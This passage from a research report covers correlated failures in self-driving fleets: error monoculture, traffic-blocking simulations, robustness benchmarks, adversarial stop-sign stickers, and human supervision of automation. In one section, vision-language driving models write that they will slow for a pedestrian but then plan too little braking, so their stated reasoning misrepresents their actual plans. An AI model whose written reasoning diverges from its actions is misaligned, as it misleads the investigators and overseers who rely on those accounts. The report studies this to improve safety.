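Kim and colleagues measured how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, whereas Eckhardt and Lee's formula concerns how often both are wrong. The comparison with random guessing is also a little unfair, since some wrong answers are more plausible than others. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes a broader version of this criticism. If two models both get easy questions right and hard ones wrong, they will agree more often than their accuracy alone would predict, even if they are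 unconnected. The amount of monoculture a researcher finds therefore depends on how they define independence.

If errors coincide because the models had the same training data, different data might fix the problem, but it might not if the questions are just hard. The cause matters less to a city planning for a power cut, which needs to know how many cars will stop at once. Eckhardt and Lee showed that shared difficulty is enough to make failures coincide.

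The figures for forecasting are higher. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events. But part of this correlation comes from the way error is measured, as the forecast minus the outcome. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they had nothing else in common.

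*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.68 between the errors of copies of the same model, so ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. This figure comes from another form of the fleet formula, 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68). A market of ten honest copies was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy, which was right 70.2% of the time.

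None of these studies tested driving software. Language models learn from much of the same internet text, while driving companies collect most of their own recordings and use different sensors, so their errors may be less alike. But their vehicles drive the same streets in the same weather. *Monoculture Robust Learning* also describes research showing that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases. Companies could therefore build in some diversity without losing accuracy, but they have little commercial reason to, and the benefit would go mostly to the city.

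### When stopped cars cut off parts of a city

A stopped car can block cars that still work, so the number of failed cars understates the harm. Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019), in *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, simulated what would happen if hackers disabled many connected cars at once. Most connected cars have human drivers. The researchers did not consider how the hackers would get in, so their results would apply equally to cars that stopped because of a software fault.

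The simulations first modelled a three-lane road, using standard equations for how drivers follow each other and change lanes, and stopped cars at random. Traffic came to a complete halt in about 85% of them. This depended on the number of disabled cars per kilometre, and the amount of other traffic made little difference. A road closes when disabled cars happen to stand almost side by side across every lane, leaving no gap for another car.

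On one kilometre of a two-lane road, two disabled cars in different lanes have a 2.8% chance of being close enough together to block the road. With six disabled cars in each lane there are 36 such pairs, and the researchers' formula gives a chance of about 64% that at least one pair blocks the road. With twelve in each lane there are 144 pairs, and the chance is 98%. Doubling the number of disabled cars quadruples the number of pairs, so a fairly small increase in their number can take a road from probably passable to almost certainly blocked.

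The researchers then took a street map of Manhattan and closed each street at random, with the probability that the formula gave for its length and number of lanes. At about 13 disabled cars per kilometre of lane, or about 30% of all cars on the road in moderate traffic, the street network broke into separate pieces and access to hospitals and fire stations fell sharply. The four largest carmakers each accounted for around 10% of registered vehicles. Disabling one of these makers' cars in the rush hour gave a more than 40% chance of breaking up the street network, and disabling two makers' cars gave a more than 95% chance. If the cars ran instead on 20 separate communication networks, each with 5% of the cars, a successful attack on any one of them would have less than a 10% chance of breaking up the street network.

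The model assumes that cars stop wherever they are and that nobody moves them. That is too pessimistic, because robotaxis can often pull over and crews can tow them away. The model may also be too optimistic, because it ignores blocked junctions on the grounds that cars stopped at random would rarely land in one. In a power cut, robotaxis stop at junctions because the signals there are dark. The researchers' other simulations also showed traffic slowing down well before streets became impassable.

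Today's fleets are far from the threshold. In simulation, more than 95% of Manhattan's street connections stayed open with 2,500 disabled cars spread across the borough, and Waymo has only about 4,000 cars across all its markets. Far fewer cars than the threshold can cause a local blockage. In one simulation with 2,500 disabled cars, over 70% of the roads just south of Central Park were impassable. Real robotaxi stoppages, such as those in San Francisco and Wuhan, have so far been local too.

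### Routing apps that send everyone the same way

Vehicles can also fail together even when each one works perfectly. Suppose 1,000 drivers can choose between two roads, and each road takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars on it. If the drivers split evenly, everyone takes 15 minutes. Now suppose some drivers use an app that sends all its users down whichever road was faster a few minutes ago, while the rest still split evenly.

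If *f* is the share of drivers who follow the app, the average journey takes 15 + 5*f*² minutes. The average delay is three seconds at 10%, 75 seconds at 50%, and five minutes at 100%, when all 1,000 cars take one road and leave the other empty. A few minutes later the app detects the empty road and sends everyone there. The advice would have been good for any one driver, and it fails only because so many drivers follow it at once.

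This toy example makes routing apps look worse than they are, because drivers without an app don't usually divide themselves evenly. If 700 of them habitually took the main road, an app that moved 200 to the other would cut the average journey from 15.8 minutes to 15. A well-designed app can also split its users between roads, or predict the congestion that its own advice will cause. Still, a small trial might look successful but reveal little about what will happen when most drivers follow the same app. An ordinary shortest-route program would create the same problem without machine learning.

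### How trouble spreads in a platoon

In a platoon, automated vehicles travel in a line and use radio messages to keep a fixed distance apart. *Quantification of Distributionally Robust Risk of Cascade of Failures* (Pandey, Liu and colleagues, 2023) examines how much a danger in one part of the line raises the risk elsewhere. In the model, each vehicle adjusts its speed by comparing its position and speed with those of the vehicles it is connected to. The messages arrive slightly late, and random disturbances such as gusts of wind push the vehicles off their targets.

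If the delay is too long for the strength of the connections, the platoon never settles, because the vehicles keep correcting errors that have already changed. More connections can therefore make a platoon less stable. Even in a stable platoon, the gaps between vehicles are correlated. Suppose the target gap is 20 metres, each gap has a standard deviation of 2 metres, and two gaps have a correlation of 0.5. If one of them has shrunk below 16 metres, the researchers' formula gives an expected 17.6 metres for the other. If the correlation is −0.5, the other gap is expected to be wider than the target, at 22.4 metres.

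Pandey and colleagues assume that every message has the same delay, that disturbances follow a bell curve, and that vehicles respond in proportion to the error. Real brakes have limits, so the last assumption fails in a pile-up, where disturbances are large. The model is more useful for comparing ways of connecting a platoon than for predicting how often one will crash. It has little direct bearing on robotaxis, because they generally control their spacing with their own sensors.

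### A bad update in a growing fleet

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, prove that the harm from a bad shared update doesn't average out as a fleet grows. Both work in the Federal Reserve system, but the paper gives only their own views. Their fleets consist of AI agents (systems that act on their own) that run on one foundation model. The mathematics doesn't depend on what the agents do, so it can be applied to cars.

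They divide the harm that each agent suffers into a part of its own and a part due to a shared event that strikes all of them at once. To measure bad days, they use expected shortfall, the average harm over some worst fraction of days, such as the worst 1%. For a very large fleet, as long as the shared event is rarer than that fraction, this comes to

harm per vehicle on the worst days = *M* × *s* ÷ *w* + *m*,

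where *s* is the daily chance of the shared event, *M* is the harm it does to each vehicle, *w* is the fraction of days that count as the worst, and *m* is the average harm from ordinary faults.

Suppose a bad update stops every car for one day in 1,000, and ordinary faults stop 0.1% of cars each day. On average, about 0.2% of the fleet is out of action. Over the worst 1% of days, the average is 10.1%, or about 1,000 cars in a fleet of 10,000 and 2,000 in a fleet of 20,000. Without the bad update, the worst-day average would fall towards 0.1% as the fleet grew.

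The numbers in this example are invented, and Nagaraj and Lee describe their own parameters as illustrative. They call fitting the model to real data the central open problem, so the theorem can't be used to estimate how often bad updates happen. The theorem is also not very surprising, because adding vehicles can't dilute an event that is assumed to hit every vehicle.

Nagaraj and Lee conclude that when a shared failure causes irreversible harm, detection comes too late, and operators can only prevent the failure or reduce the share of the fleet exposed to it. An operator can reduce that share by sending an update to 5% of its cars first. This works well for a fault that shows up within a day or two. It does little against one that appears only at dark junctions, because the first 5% may not encounter such a junction before the rest get the update.

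Nagaraj and Lee also show that agents with different models and no shared fault can still develop a shared risk if they respond to each other more strongly under stress. Something roughly similar can happen in traffic, where one company's stalled cars can trap another's behind them even if the two companies share no software.

Remote assistance can also create shared risk, because the cars rely on the same staff. If each request took a minute, Waymo's 70 assistants could answer 70 a minute. If each of its 3,000 cars asked for help once every two hours, there would be 25 requests a minute, well within that capacity. If a power cut made each car ask every half hour, there would be 100 a minute, and the queue would at first grow by 30 every minute. Doubling both the fleet and the staff would leave the same proportional shortfall. A larger team copes better when requests bunch up by chance, so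 a growing company may be tempted to employ fewer assistants per car, which would make the shortfall in a power cut worse.

### People fail together too

Human drivers also fail together for reasons other than fog and holidays. Many already follow the same routing apps. Even people working alone can make shared mistakes, as they did in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

Under the correlation formula, the spread widens roughly with the number of drivers multiplied by their correlation, so a fair comparison between machines and people has to account for both. A fleet of 4,000 robotaxis with a correlation of 0.01 and a city of 400,000 human drivers with a correlation of 0.0001 both have a standard deviation about 6.4 times what independence would predict, even though the human correlation is far too weak to notice between any two people.

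Some evidence suggests that human drivers rarely fail together on the scale these models describe. Vivek and colleagues found no more than about 30 simultaneous accidents in New York's records, far fewer than it would take to fragment Manhattan's street network. But accident records don't count people stuck in snow or drivers who run out of fuel in an evacuation, and these cases resemble a stalled robotaxi more than a collision does. After a storm, each driver decides when to set off again, and some manage it sooner than others. The vehicles in a fleet, however, may all have to wait for the same repair or the same team of assistants, though an over-the-air fix can then restart them all at once.

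## Laboratory and simulator tests of learned models

The theory shows how a learned model could fail in new conditions, but not how badly real models fail. Researchers measure that by changing the conditions on purpose.

### Snow, fog and unfamiliar roads

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, tested standard object detectors on photographs with added snow, fog, blur and other defects. They used 15 kinds of defect at five levels of severity, and the detectors had not been trained on any of them. Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, kept about 60% of its usual score on fairly simple photographs but only 33% on street scenes with many small objects.

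Detectors built on more powerful image networks kept more of their performance. Training on photographs repainted in the styles of different artists also helped, probably because it made the networks rely on shape instead of texture. However, earlier work that Michaelis and colleagues cite found that training a network on one kind of distortion did not improve its performance on others.

A car whose detection rate drops may still avoid a crash, because it looks at the same scene many times. If its detector misses a pedestrian in 40% of video frames, and the misses are independent, the chance of missing ten frames in a row is about 1 in 10,000. But snow that hides the pedestrian in one frame will probably hide them in the next, so the true chance is between that and 40%.

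Newer tests measure the path a model plans as well as what it detects. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) reports results for DriveVLM, a vision-language model (one that processes images and text together). On clean images, an average of 0.29% of its plans led to a collision, compared with 0.45% in the heaviest fog, 0.49% in the heaviest snow and 0.54%, nearly double the clean-image rate, in the deepest darkness. These results can't be compared directly with those from 2019, which measured detection.

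Real footage of rainy driving often comes from different places than dry footage, so a model may do worse on it because of the roads and not the rain. *The Constant Eye* (2026) separates the two effects by using an image generator to change how a scene looks while keeping its layout. The end-to-end driving models in that test were fragile even when only the appearance changed.

Learned driving models can also fail on unfamiliar road layouts, even when the weather stays the same. In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) trained models in one town of CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, and tested them on roundabouts, hills and oddly angled turns that were absent from the training data. One earlier method had succeeded almost every time when its developers moved it from that town to an ordinary second one,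 but it succeeded in 8% of trials on roundabouts. Filos and colleagues' best method succeeded in 42%.

### Driving models on altered routes

Tests in CARLA usually reuse the kinds of scenario the models trained on, so a high score may reflect memory. To avoid this, *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) uses 100 pairs of routes. Both routes in a pair have the same road and traffic, but one contains something new, such as an animal crossing where a pedestrian normally would. Across seven learned models, the success rate fell by an average of 22.8% of its original value on the routes with something new. The rate for SimLingo, a vision-language driving model, fell from 79% to 55%.

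How much a model's performance fell depended on what the change required it to do. The four strongest models lost an average of 7% of their combined score when they had to slow or stop for something that looked unfamiliar. They lost 34% when they had to steer around an unfamiliar obstacle, and 54% when they had to do something rare in their training, such as wait at a completely blocked road. They were good at ignoring irrelevant objects, although one, PlanT 2.0, swerved to avoid a mailbox that was not in its way.

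Some tests placed a wall across the road, usually printed with a picture of a road. All four models scored close to 100 without the wall and zero with it, including one whose lidar could measure the wall directly. Few drivers will ever meet such a wall, but PlanT 2.0 also failed at roadworks, a more ordinary situation. Its score fell from 100 to zero when the researchers removed the traffic cones but left the large warning sign. The simulator gives this model the exact position of every object, so perception errors can't explain the result. The model had apparently learned to change lanes for cones, a rule that fits the training examples just as well as "change lanes when something blocks the road".

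Some failures in these tests would do little harm on a real street. When the researchers covered parts of stop signs with snow or stickers, SimLingo's stop-sign violations rose from 6% to 33% of scenarios. The model still recognised the signs but stopped too far from the line, which the CARLA simulator penalises.

Developers have since closed part of the gap on these routes. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) describes a model that also learns from situations its own driving led to, in the moments shortly before an expert took over. The approach is based on the same idea as DAgger, the older remedy for compounding errors. The model's success rate on the altered routes was about 11 percentage points higher than SimLingo's, and it slowed and stopped at blocked roads, although its training had included no blocked roads.

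In *ROSE-Drive*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) left the driving models unchanged and added software around them, including programs for merging and passing obstacles and a final safety check. SimLingo's success rate on Bench2Drive, a standard set of 220 CARLA routes, rose from 67% to 89%, and success rates on Fail2Drive also rose. However, the team developed successive versions of its software on these two benchmarks, so the developers already knew the routes. On 36 routes kept out of development, SimLingo's driving score rose from 22 to 47 out of 100, a large improvement that still left the system far from reliable.

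### Recognising a hazard without braking for it

In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) used real camera footage instead of a simulator. They inserted a pedestrian or a stationary car into the vehicle's path, changed nothing else in the images except the object's shadow, and compared each model's plans with and without the object. The vehicle would have reached the object in half a second to two seconds. The objects were easy to see, and an ordinary detector found them in 99.3% of the front-camera images.

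The six models mostly kept driving. The best result came from Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5 when it had two seconds to respond to a standing pedestrian, and even then 62% of its plans were unsafe. Four of the models barely slowed down, reducing the impact speed by less than 2 km/h in the collisions they did not avoid. Some collisions were physically unavoidable when the models had only half a second to respond, but excluding those hardly changed the results.

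Alpamayo 1.5 and its successor write out their reasoning before planning a path. In the great majority of scenes where researchers had inserted a pedestrian, the models wrote that the car should slow or stop for the pedestrian, but then usually planned too little braking to avoid a collision. Even when the researchers instructed them to stop immediately, both models collided in most cases. The written reasoning could therefore mislead an investigator who read nothing else into concluding that the car had been about to stop.

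Training for better everyday driving seems to have made one of the models, ReCogDrive, worse in emergencies. Over three stages of training, its score on a standard benchmark rose from 84.1 to 90.8, but the share of low-speed scenes in which its reaction to a stationary car prevented an unsafe outcome fell from about 10% to about 3%. This is probably because the standard data contain few emergencies, so handling them well does almost nothing to improve the model's results in training.

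The researchers reduced this weakness by giving an earlier version of ReCogDrive a short course of extra training on edited scenes, with examples of hard braking. Its reactions then prevented an unsafe outcome in about 41% of the test scenes, compared with 0.5% before, while its score for ordinary driving fell only from 86.2 to 86.0. The model also improved at reacting to animals, which the extra training had not included. In unedited photographs of real stationary vehicles, the share of safe plans rose from 7% to 54%. These results suggest that the model could already recognise a blocked road but lacked practice in responding to one.

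### How a system might detect that it is out of its depth

A car that can't handle a scene could still stop or ask for help if its software detected the problem in time. One approach uses a density estimate, in which a model assigns a probability to each path that a good driver might take. If even the best path looks improbable, the scene may be unfamiliar. Filos and colleagues checked the estimate four seconds before the crash in 50 scenes that ended in crashes, and found that it did not work as a warning. A model that was not trained on roundabouts can misjudge which paths are probable there, just as it can choose the wrong path.

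An ensemble, a group of models trained separately for the same task, worked better. Filos and colleagues trained each member on a different random sample of the same recordings. This training leads the members to similar outputs in familiar scenes, but they can differ more in unfamiliar ones. The amount of disagreement four seconds before a crash provided a useful warning.

A car can also use disagreement between models to choose its path. Suppose three models rate a swerve at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01 out of 1, and rate braking at 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6. The swerve has the higher average, but one model rated it close to zero. The more pessimistic of Filos and colleagues' two methods compares each option's lowest rating, so it would select braking. On roundabouts this method succeeded in 42% of trials, compared with 20% for a single model of the same general type.

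The members of an ensemble can all make the same mistake because they learn from the same recordings. If every recording of roadworks includes cones, all the members may learn to look for cones and wrongly classify a lane with roadworks but no cones as clear. Knight and Leveson found that even independently written programs can share mistakes, and models trained on the same data should be more prone to this.

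Misbehaviour prediction looks for signs that a self-driving car is about to fail. The existing tool SelfOracle uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild familiar images and tends to rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. Foresee, the tool presented in Naziri and Stocco's *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), instead projects where nearby vehicles and pedestrians are heading and looks for near misses. It then reruns those moments with small changes, such as replacing the vehicle that came close with a different one. Across 34,416 simulations, Foresee exposed 38% more failures than SelfOracle.

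Foresee is a way to find faults before deployment, and it gets the positions of other road users from the simulator. A similar monitor in a real car would depend on the car's own perception, so it could not warn about a pedestrian the sensors had missed. There is also no agreed way to choose between warning methods. According to *ControlledShifts* (2026), researchers who predict the movements of other road users have no shared basis for comparing how well their models cope with changed conditions.

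### Missed warnings and needless stops

Any warning system needs a threshold, and raising it reduces false alarms but misses more dangers. In an invented example, a monitor gives each minute of driving a warning score, and the car stops or asks for help whenever the score exceeds the threshold. Scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 for ordinary minutes and 3 for dangerous ones. Out of 100,000 minutes, 100 are dangerous.

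| Threshold | Dangerous minutes caught | Dangerous minutes missed | Needless stops or requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 2 | 15,850 |
| 2 | 84 | 16 | 2,270 |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 135 |
| 4 | 16 | 84 | 3 |

Danger is so rare that even a fairly good monitor produces mostly false alarms when its threshold is low enough to catch most of the danger. A fleet of 3,000 cars drives 100,000 minutes in just over half an hour. With the threshold at 2, the monitor would produce about 71 alerts a minute across the fleet, enough to occupy all 70 of Waymo's remote assistants if each alert took a minute. With the threshold at 3, it would produce fewer than six a minute but miss half the dangerous minutes.

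A threshold that works on a normal day may fail on an unusual one. If snow raised the score of every ordinary minute by 1, a fleet with its threshold at 3 would get 2,270 needless alerts instead of 135, and the alerts would come from all over the city at once. A better monitor can catch more dangerous minutes without adding needless alerts. If dangerous minutes scored 4 on average instead of 3, a threshold of 3 would catch 84 of them with the same 135 needless alerts.

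Filos and colleagues set their threshold by deciding in advance what share of dangerous cases they would accept missing. The number of needless stops then depends on how good the monitor is. An operator might instead set the threshold by the number of requests its staff can answer, but it would then have to accept whatever share of dangerous cases the monitor missed.

The same trade-off also appears within a single driving model. After its extra training, ReCogDrive planned to travel at least 20% less distance in 0.9% of ordinary scenes, though it never braked very hard in them. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for another model, AutoVLA. Training in a simulator that responds to the car's actions raised AutoVLA's rate of safe passage in a difficult scenario from 60% to 79%, but lowered its progress in a matching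 control scenario from 0.948 to 0.915 out of 1.

A model can become more cautious without driving more slowly, however. In the same experiments, ReCogDrive's safe passage rose from 15% to 86%, and its progress in the control scenario rose from 0.747 to 0.954. A third model began with a perfect record in the control scenario, but it had hardly moved, with a progress score of 0.041. A test that counted only collisions would still rate it highly. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) points out that counting only arrivals is also misleading, because a car that correctly stops at an impassable gap gets the same result as one that fails.

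### Objects made to fool a sign reader

A physical adversarial example is an object, such as a patterned sticker on a stop sign, designed to make a model misclassify its input. In early studies on research models, three methods published in 2018, 2019 and 2022 hid signs from the models in their main tests between 60% and 99% of the time. Against models they had not been designed for, the methods succeeded about half the time on average.

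In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the computer security conference NDSS 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) reproduced these three methods and tested them on four commercially available car models. The cars recognised every untouched sign. The attacks failed in every run for 28 of the 30 combinations of car, sign and attack. For the other two, they succeeded in all three of their runs, and both times the same car model failed to recognise a stop sign.

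The attacks that succeeded on one car did not work on the other car that could read stop signs, and the same methods did not keep the first car from detecting a speed limit sign. One sticker therefore probably won't work on every maker's cars, which is encouraging for a city with several suppliers. This is less reassuring for any one maker, because a sticker that works every time on one car may well work on every other car of that model with the same software.

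The team suspects that memory protects many commercial systems. Three of the four cars kept a detected sign in memory until they had driven past it, even if it had been out of sight for a minute. A sticker must therefore hide the sign at every moment when the car might detect it. A sticker with a 90% chance of hiding the sign at each of ten independent moments would hide it at all ten only 35% of the time. Memory makes fake signs more effective, because one false detection is enough. A fake with a 10% chance of being detected at each of the ten moments would have a 65% chance overall.

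Memory can't be the whole explanation. The one car without memory resisted every attack, and the car that the stickers fooled had it. The tests were also small and took place in mild conditions, at 5 mph on sunny afternoons in a rooftop car park. They used attacks developed on public models, so they do not show how well the cars would resist an attack designed for a particular product. They measured whether the car displayed the sign to its driver, who could still see a stickered stop sign and brake.

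### From the simulator to the road

The driving models in these experiments came from research groups or were openly available, unlike the sign readers in the four cars. A robotaxi has additional sensors, separate safety checks and remote staff, and its developers have far more driving data. ReCogDrive's failure to brake for a pedestrian therefore cannot be used to estimate how often a Waymo car would fail to brake. But it shows that a model can score well on standard tests and still have a serious weakness, which is a reason to ask companies for evidence of how their systems perform in emergencies specifically.

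The choice of test also involves a compromise. CARLA is closed-loop, meaning the model's actions change what it encounters next, so small mistakes can compound as they would on a road. But its images come from a game engine, and it has few scripted scenes, which lets models overfit to the simulator, according to *LaWanle* (2026). Tests on recorded footage have realistic images but are usually open-loop, so the model's plan is scored but doesn't affect what the model encounters next. In ReactBench-AD, for example, a model that would have braked harder a moment later got no credit for doing so.

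Better results in open-loop tests may not make a car safer. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) notes that these gains often fail to carry over to closed-loop driving, where the model's actions affect the situations it faces next. In its experiments, an initial round of open-loop training cut AutoVLA's rate of safe passage through a difficult scenario from 60% to 23%, before closed-loop training raised it again. The same kind of training helped ReCogDrive, so the effect is hard to predict.

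Simulators that reconstruct real streets from recordings could produce realistic images and respond to the car's actions. *Beyond Infraction Scores* considers them a natural next step, but still too computationally demanding for the many repeated runs needed to find exactly where a model starts to fail. The accuracy of the reconstructed gaps and distances is also hard to certify, which matters when testing whether a car can fit past an obstacle.

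Gerstenecker and colleagues argue that robustness in the CARLA simulator is necessary but not sufficient for robustness on real roads, and they do not claim that their results transfer directly. It is doubtful that robustness in CARLA is even necessary for models trained on real footage, because CARLA's synthetic images are themselves a large change for such models, as Theodoridis and colleagues point out. A model could fail in the simulator because the images differ from its training footage, and still stop for a blocked road in a real city.

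## Experiments on the people who supervise automated systems

A driving model that recognises a pedestrian but plans too little braking may do no harm if someone is watching and brakes in time. Private cars with driver assistance and airliners on autopilot both depend on this kind of human supervision. It works only if the person notices a rare failure quickly and still has the skill to deal with it.

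### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why supervising automated systems is difficult. It deals mainly with industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge argued that designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator therefore gets the hardest cases and loses the routine work that used to provide practice for handling them.

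Physical skills fade with disuse. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level, but after months of only watching, the same operator may keep overshooting as a novice does. The operator then has to take over just when something has gone wrong and the job demands more skill than usual, without a feel for the current state of the plant. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to develop that feel.

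Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not monitor effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working. A control system can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control, so she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

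Bainbridge argued from earlier studies and did not run an experiment of her own. Her paper predates today's driving models by decades, but one of its points is stronger for them because they are opaque. She held that operators can check a computer's decisions in detail only if they can follow its methods and keep up with its speed. Nobody can check a network this way when it makes hundreds of driving decisions a minute.

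### Watching a system that seldom fails

Automation complacency is the tendency to check a system less because it has worked well so far. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) examines how supervision changes over repeated drives. In a Munich simulator, 45 people each made five 25-minute drives over about two weeks using Level 2 automation, which a driver must supervise. Cameras tracked their eyes, and the car warned anyone who looked away for more than 5 seconds at a stretch or 10 seconds out of 30, in line with a current UN regulation and a European safety-rating protocol.

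Late in the last drive, the car headed for a construction barrier without slowing or warning the driver. A driver who passed the speed sign in front of the barrier at 30 km/h had 5.8 seconds to react. For 22 of the drivers, the system had worked perfectly until then. The other 23 had met five limits of the system on every drive, and each time the car sounded an alert and handed back control four seconds later.

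| Response to the barrier | No earlier limits (22 drivers) | Announced limits on every drive (23 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| Acted only after passing the speed sign | 19 | 15 |
| Came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, or collided | 8 | 4 |
| Collided | 2 | 1 |

If we picked one driver at random from each group, the one who had experienced announced limits would have reacted sooner about 67% of the time. The limits may not explain all of that difference, because Nkusi and colleagues ran the two groups months apart and the group with limits trusted the system less before its first drive. There were also too few collisions to compare the groups. But the barrier was easy to see and the car was slow, so even three collisions among 45 drivers is a poor result.

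The eye monitor did not prevent this. A driver can meet such a monitor's requirements and still supervise less carefully. Drivers in both groups looked away from the road around 20% of the time, with little change from drive to drive. Among those who encountered no limits, individual glances away seemed to get longer over the first four drives, although Nkusi and colleagues did not test this trend statistically.

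Drivers can watch the road and still fail to prevent a crash. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) reports three experiments with 106 drivers on a test track. After half an hour of highly reliable automated driving, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Drivers had received explicit instructions about the system's limits, and reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Still, 21 of 76 hit the object while looking at it, apparently because they expected the car to avoid it. In a later analysis of 76 drivers in this scenario, only those with high trust in the system crashed.

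A single failure may make drivers more watchful only briefly. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, found that drivers' trust in a simulated car fell immediately after a failure but then recovered fully, and their extra monitoring faded as soon as the failure ended. Nkusi and colleagues describe four-week field trials in which drivers using the automation became more likely over time to be distracted and to take their hands off the wheel, though those cars used systems from 2017.

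### Taking over at short notice

In Level 3 automation, drivers may do something else, such as read, but must take back control when the car signals them to. Researchers usually measure takeover time from that signal. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) reviews studies in which average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly when busy with another task, especially a mentally demanding one. In 2.72 seconds, a car travels about 38 metres at 50 km/h and about 91 metres at 120 km/h.

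The average takeover time is a poor guide to safety because a few drivers take much longer than the rest. Suppose, using invented but plausible figures, that takeover times follow a log-normal distribution (a curve with a long tail of slow responses) with a median of 2.5 seconds and an average of 2.8. About 36% of drivers would need more than three seconds, and 0.3% would need more than ten. A manufacturer that allowed five seconds because the average was under three would give about 8% of drivers too little time.

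*Assessing data imbalance correction methods and gaze entropy for collision prediction* summarises earlier research which found that drivers have enough time to take over when a collision is five seconds away, but that three seconds is highly critical. The drivers in Munich had 5.8 seconds at the speed limit, yet 12 of the 45 collided or came within 1.5 seconds of a collision. Their car never asked them to take over, so they first had to realise that it was failing. Five seconds may therefore be enough only after an alarm.

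Manual drivers also miss hazards, so a fair test of supervised automation compares it with manual driving. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* made this comparison in a simulator. People who supervised the automation made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later than people who drove manually, and had less time left before a collision. Most manual drivers responded to hazards proactively.

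### Assisting several cars from a distance

A remote assistant usually has more time than a driver in the car, but may have to deal with several cars. In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) asked 23 people with no experience of remote operation to guide simulated cars through roadworks. Between one and four cars needed help at once, and the participant had two minutes to get them all through. Each person used three interfaces, in which they drew the car's path with the mouse, clicked a series of points, or chose from paths the software suggested.

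Participants rated their workload on a 20-point scale. The average rose from 5.5 with one car to 7.8 with two, 8.9 with three and 9.5 with four. With more cars, they also left more requests unresolved and kept stopped cars waiting longer. Compared with a single request, cars also strayed about 17% further from the middle of the lane when there were two requests, and 25% further when there were four.

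The choice of interface mattered about as much as the number of cars. Average workload was 6.1 with suggested paths, 8.0 with clicked points and 9.7 with drawn paths. Drawing left the most requests unresolved, and the gap was widest with four cars. But choosing from suggestions works only if the software can suggest a good path. Colley and colleagues assumed that it could, and that the car lacked only permission or confidence. If the software has misinterpreted the scene, all its suggestions may be bad, and the assistant may need one of the slower methods.

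The experiment resembles a sudden surge of requests more than an ordinary shift. Such a surge overwhelmed Waymo's staff during the San Francisco power cut. The experiment also did little to measure whether assistants understand what they are looking at. A quick reply can be wrong, as a Waymo assistant's was in a case involving a school bus.

*fNIRS, EEG, ECG, and GSR*, which concerns control rooms and remote ship operation, notes that errors become more likely when people have too much to do, and also when they have too little and become bored, drowsy or inattentive. An operator that hires enough assistants for its busiest day will leave many of them with little to do on most other days.

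### What pilots forget

Airline pilots have supervised automation for decades, so studying them can test Bainbridge's prediction that skills fade. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft.

The 16 pilots had retained their hand-flying skills well. On the way into the airport, they missed 15% of their speed targets by more than 10 knots when they flew without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows which control movements to make. They missed 8% by that margin with the autopilot on, and the difference could be due to chance. Yet only two of the pilots said they at least sometimes practised with all these aids off.

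The pilots did much worse at navigation. Casner and colleagues took away the flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and directs it from one waypoint to the next. Only one pilot then completed the arrival, the approach and the climb away from an abandoned landing without a significant error. Three descended below the minimum altitude, and six did not fly the published heading after abandoning the landing. Nearly all the pilots could still operate the older radio equipment, but they made serious mistakes because they lost track of where they were and what came next.

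The pilots also had trouble with failed instruments. When the researchers blocked the airspeed sensors and switched off the automatic failure alerts, all 16 pilots said something was wrong and 15 diagnosed the problem. But 15 followed the false reading until the stall warning went off, and half the pilots set it off at least four times.

Pilots reported thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with the flight management computer and 5% without it. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who don't follow the computer's work lose the skills it replaces. Some pilots may also be less attentive in general, and 16 people are too few to tell which explanation is right.

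The experiment has no baseline, since nobody had tested these pilots when they still navigated by hand. The researchers also told the copilot to offer no advice, which made the task harder than on a real flight. However, Casner and colleagues cite a 1971 study that tested pilots before and after four months without flying. It found the same pattern, with hand-eye skills largely intact and cognitive skills much worse.

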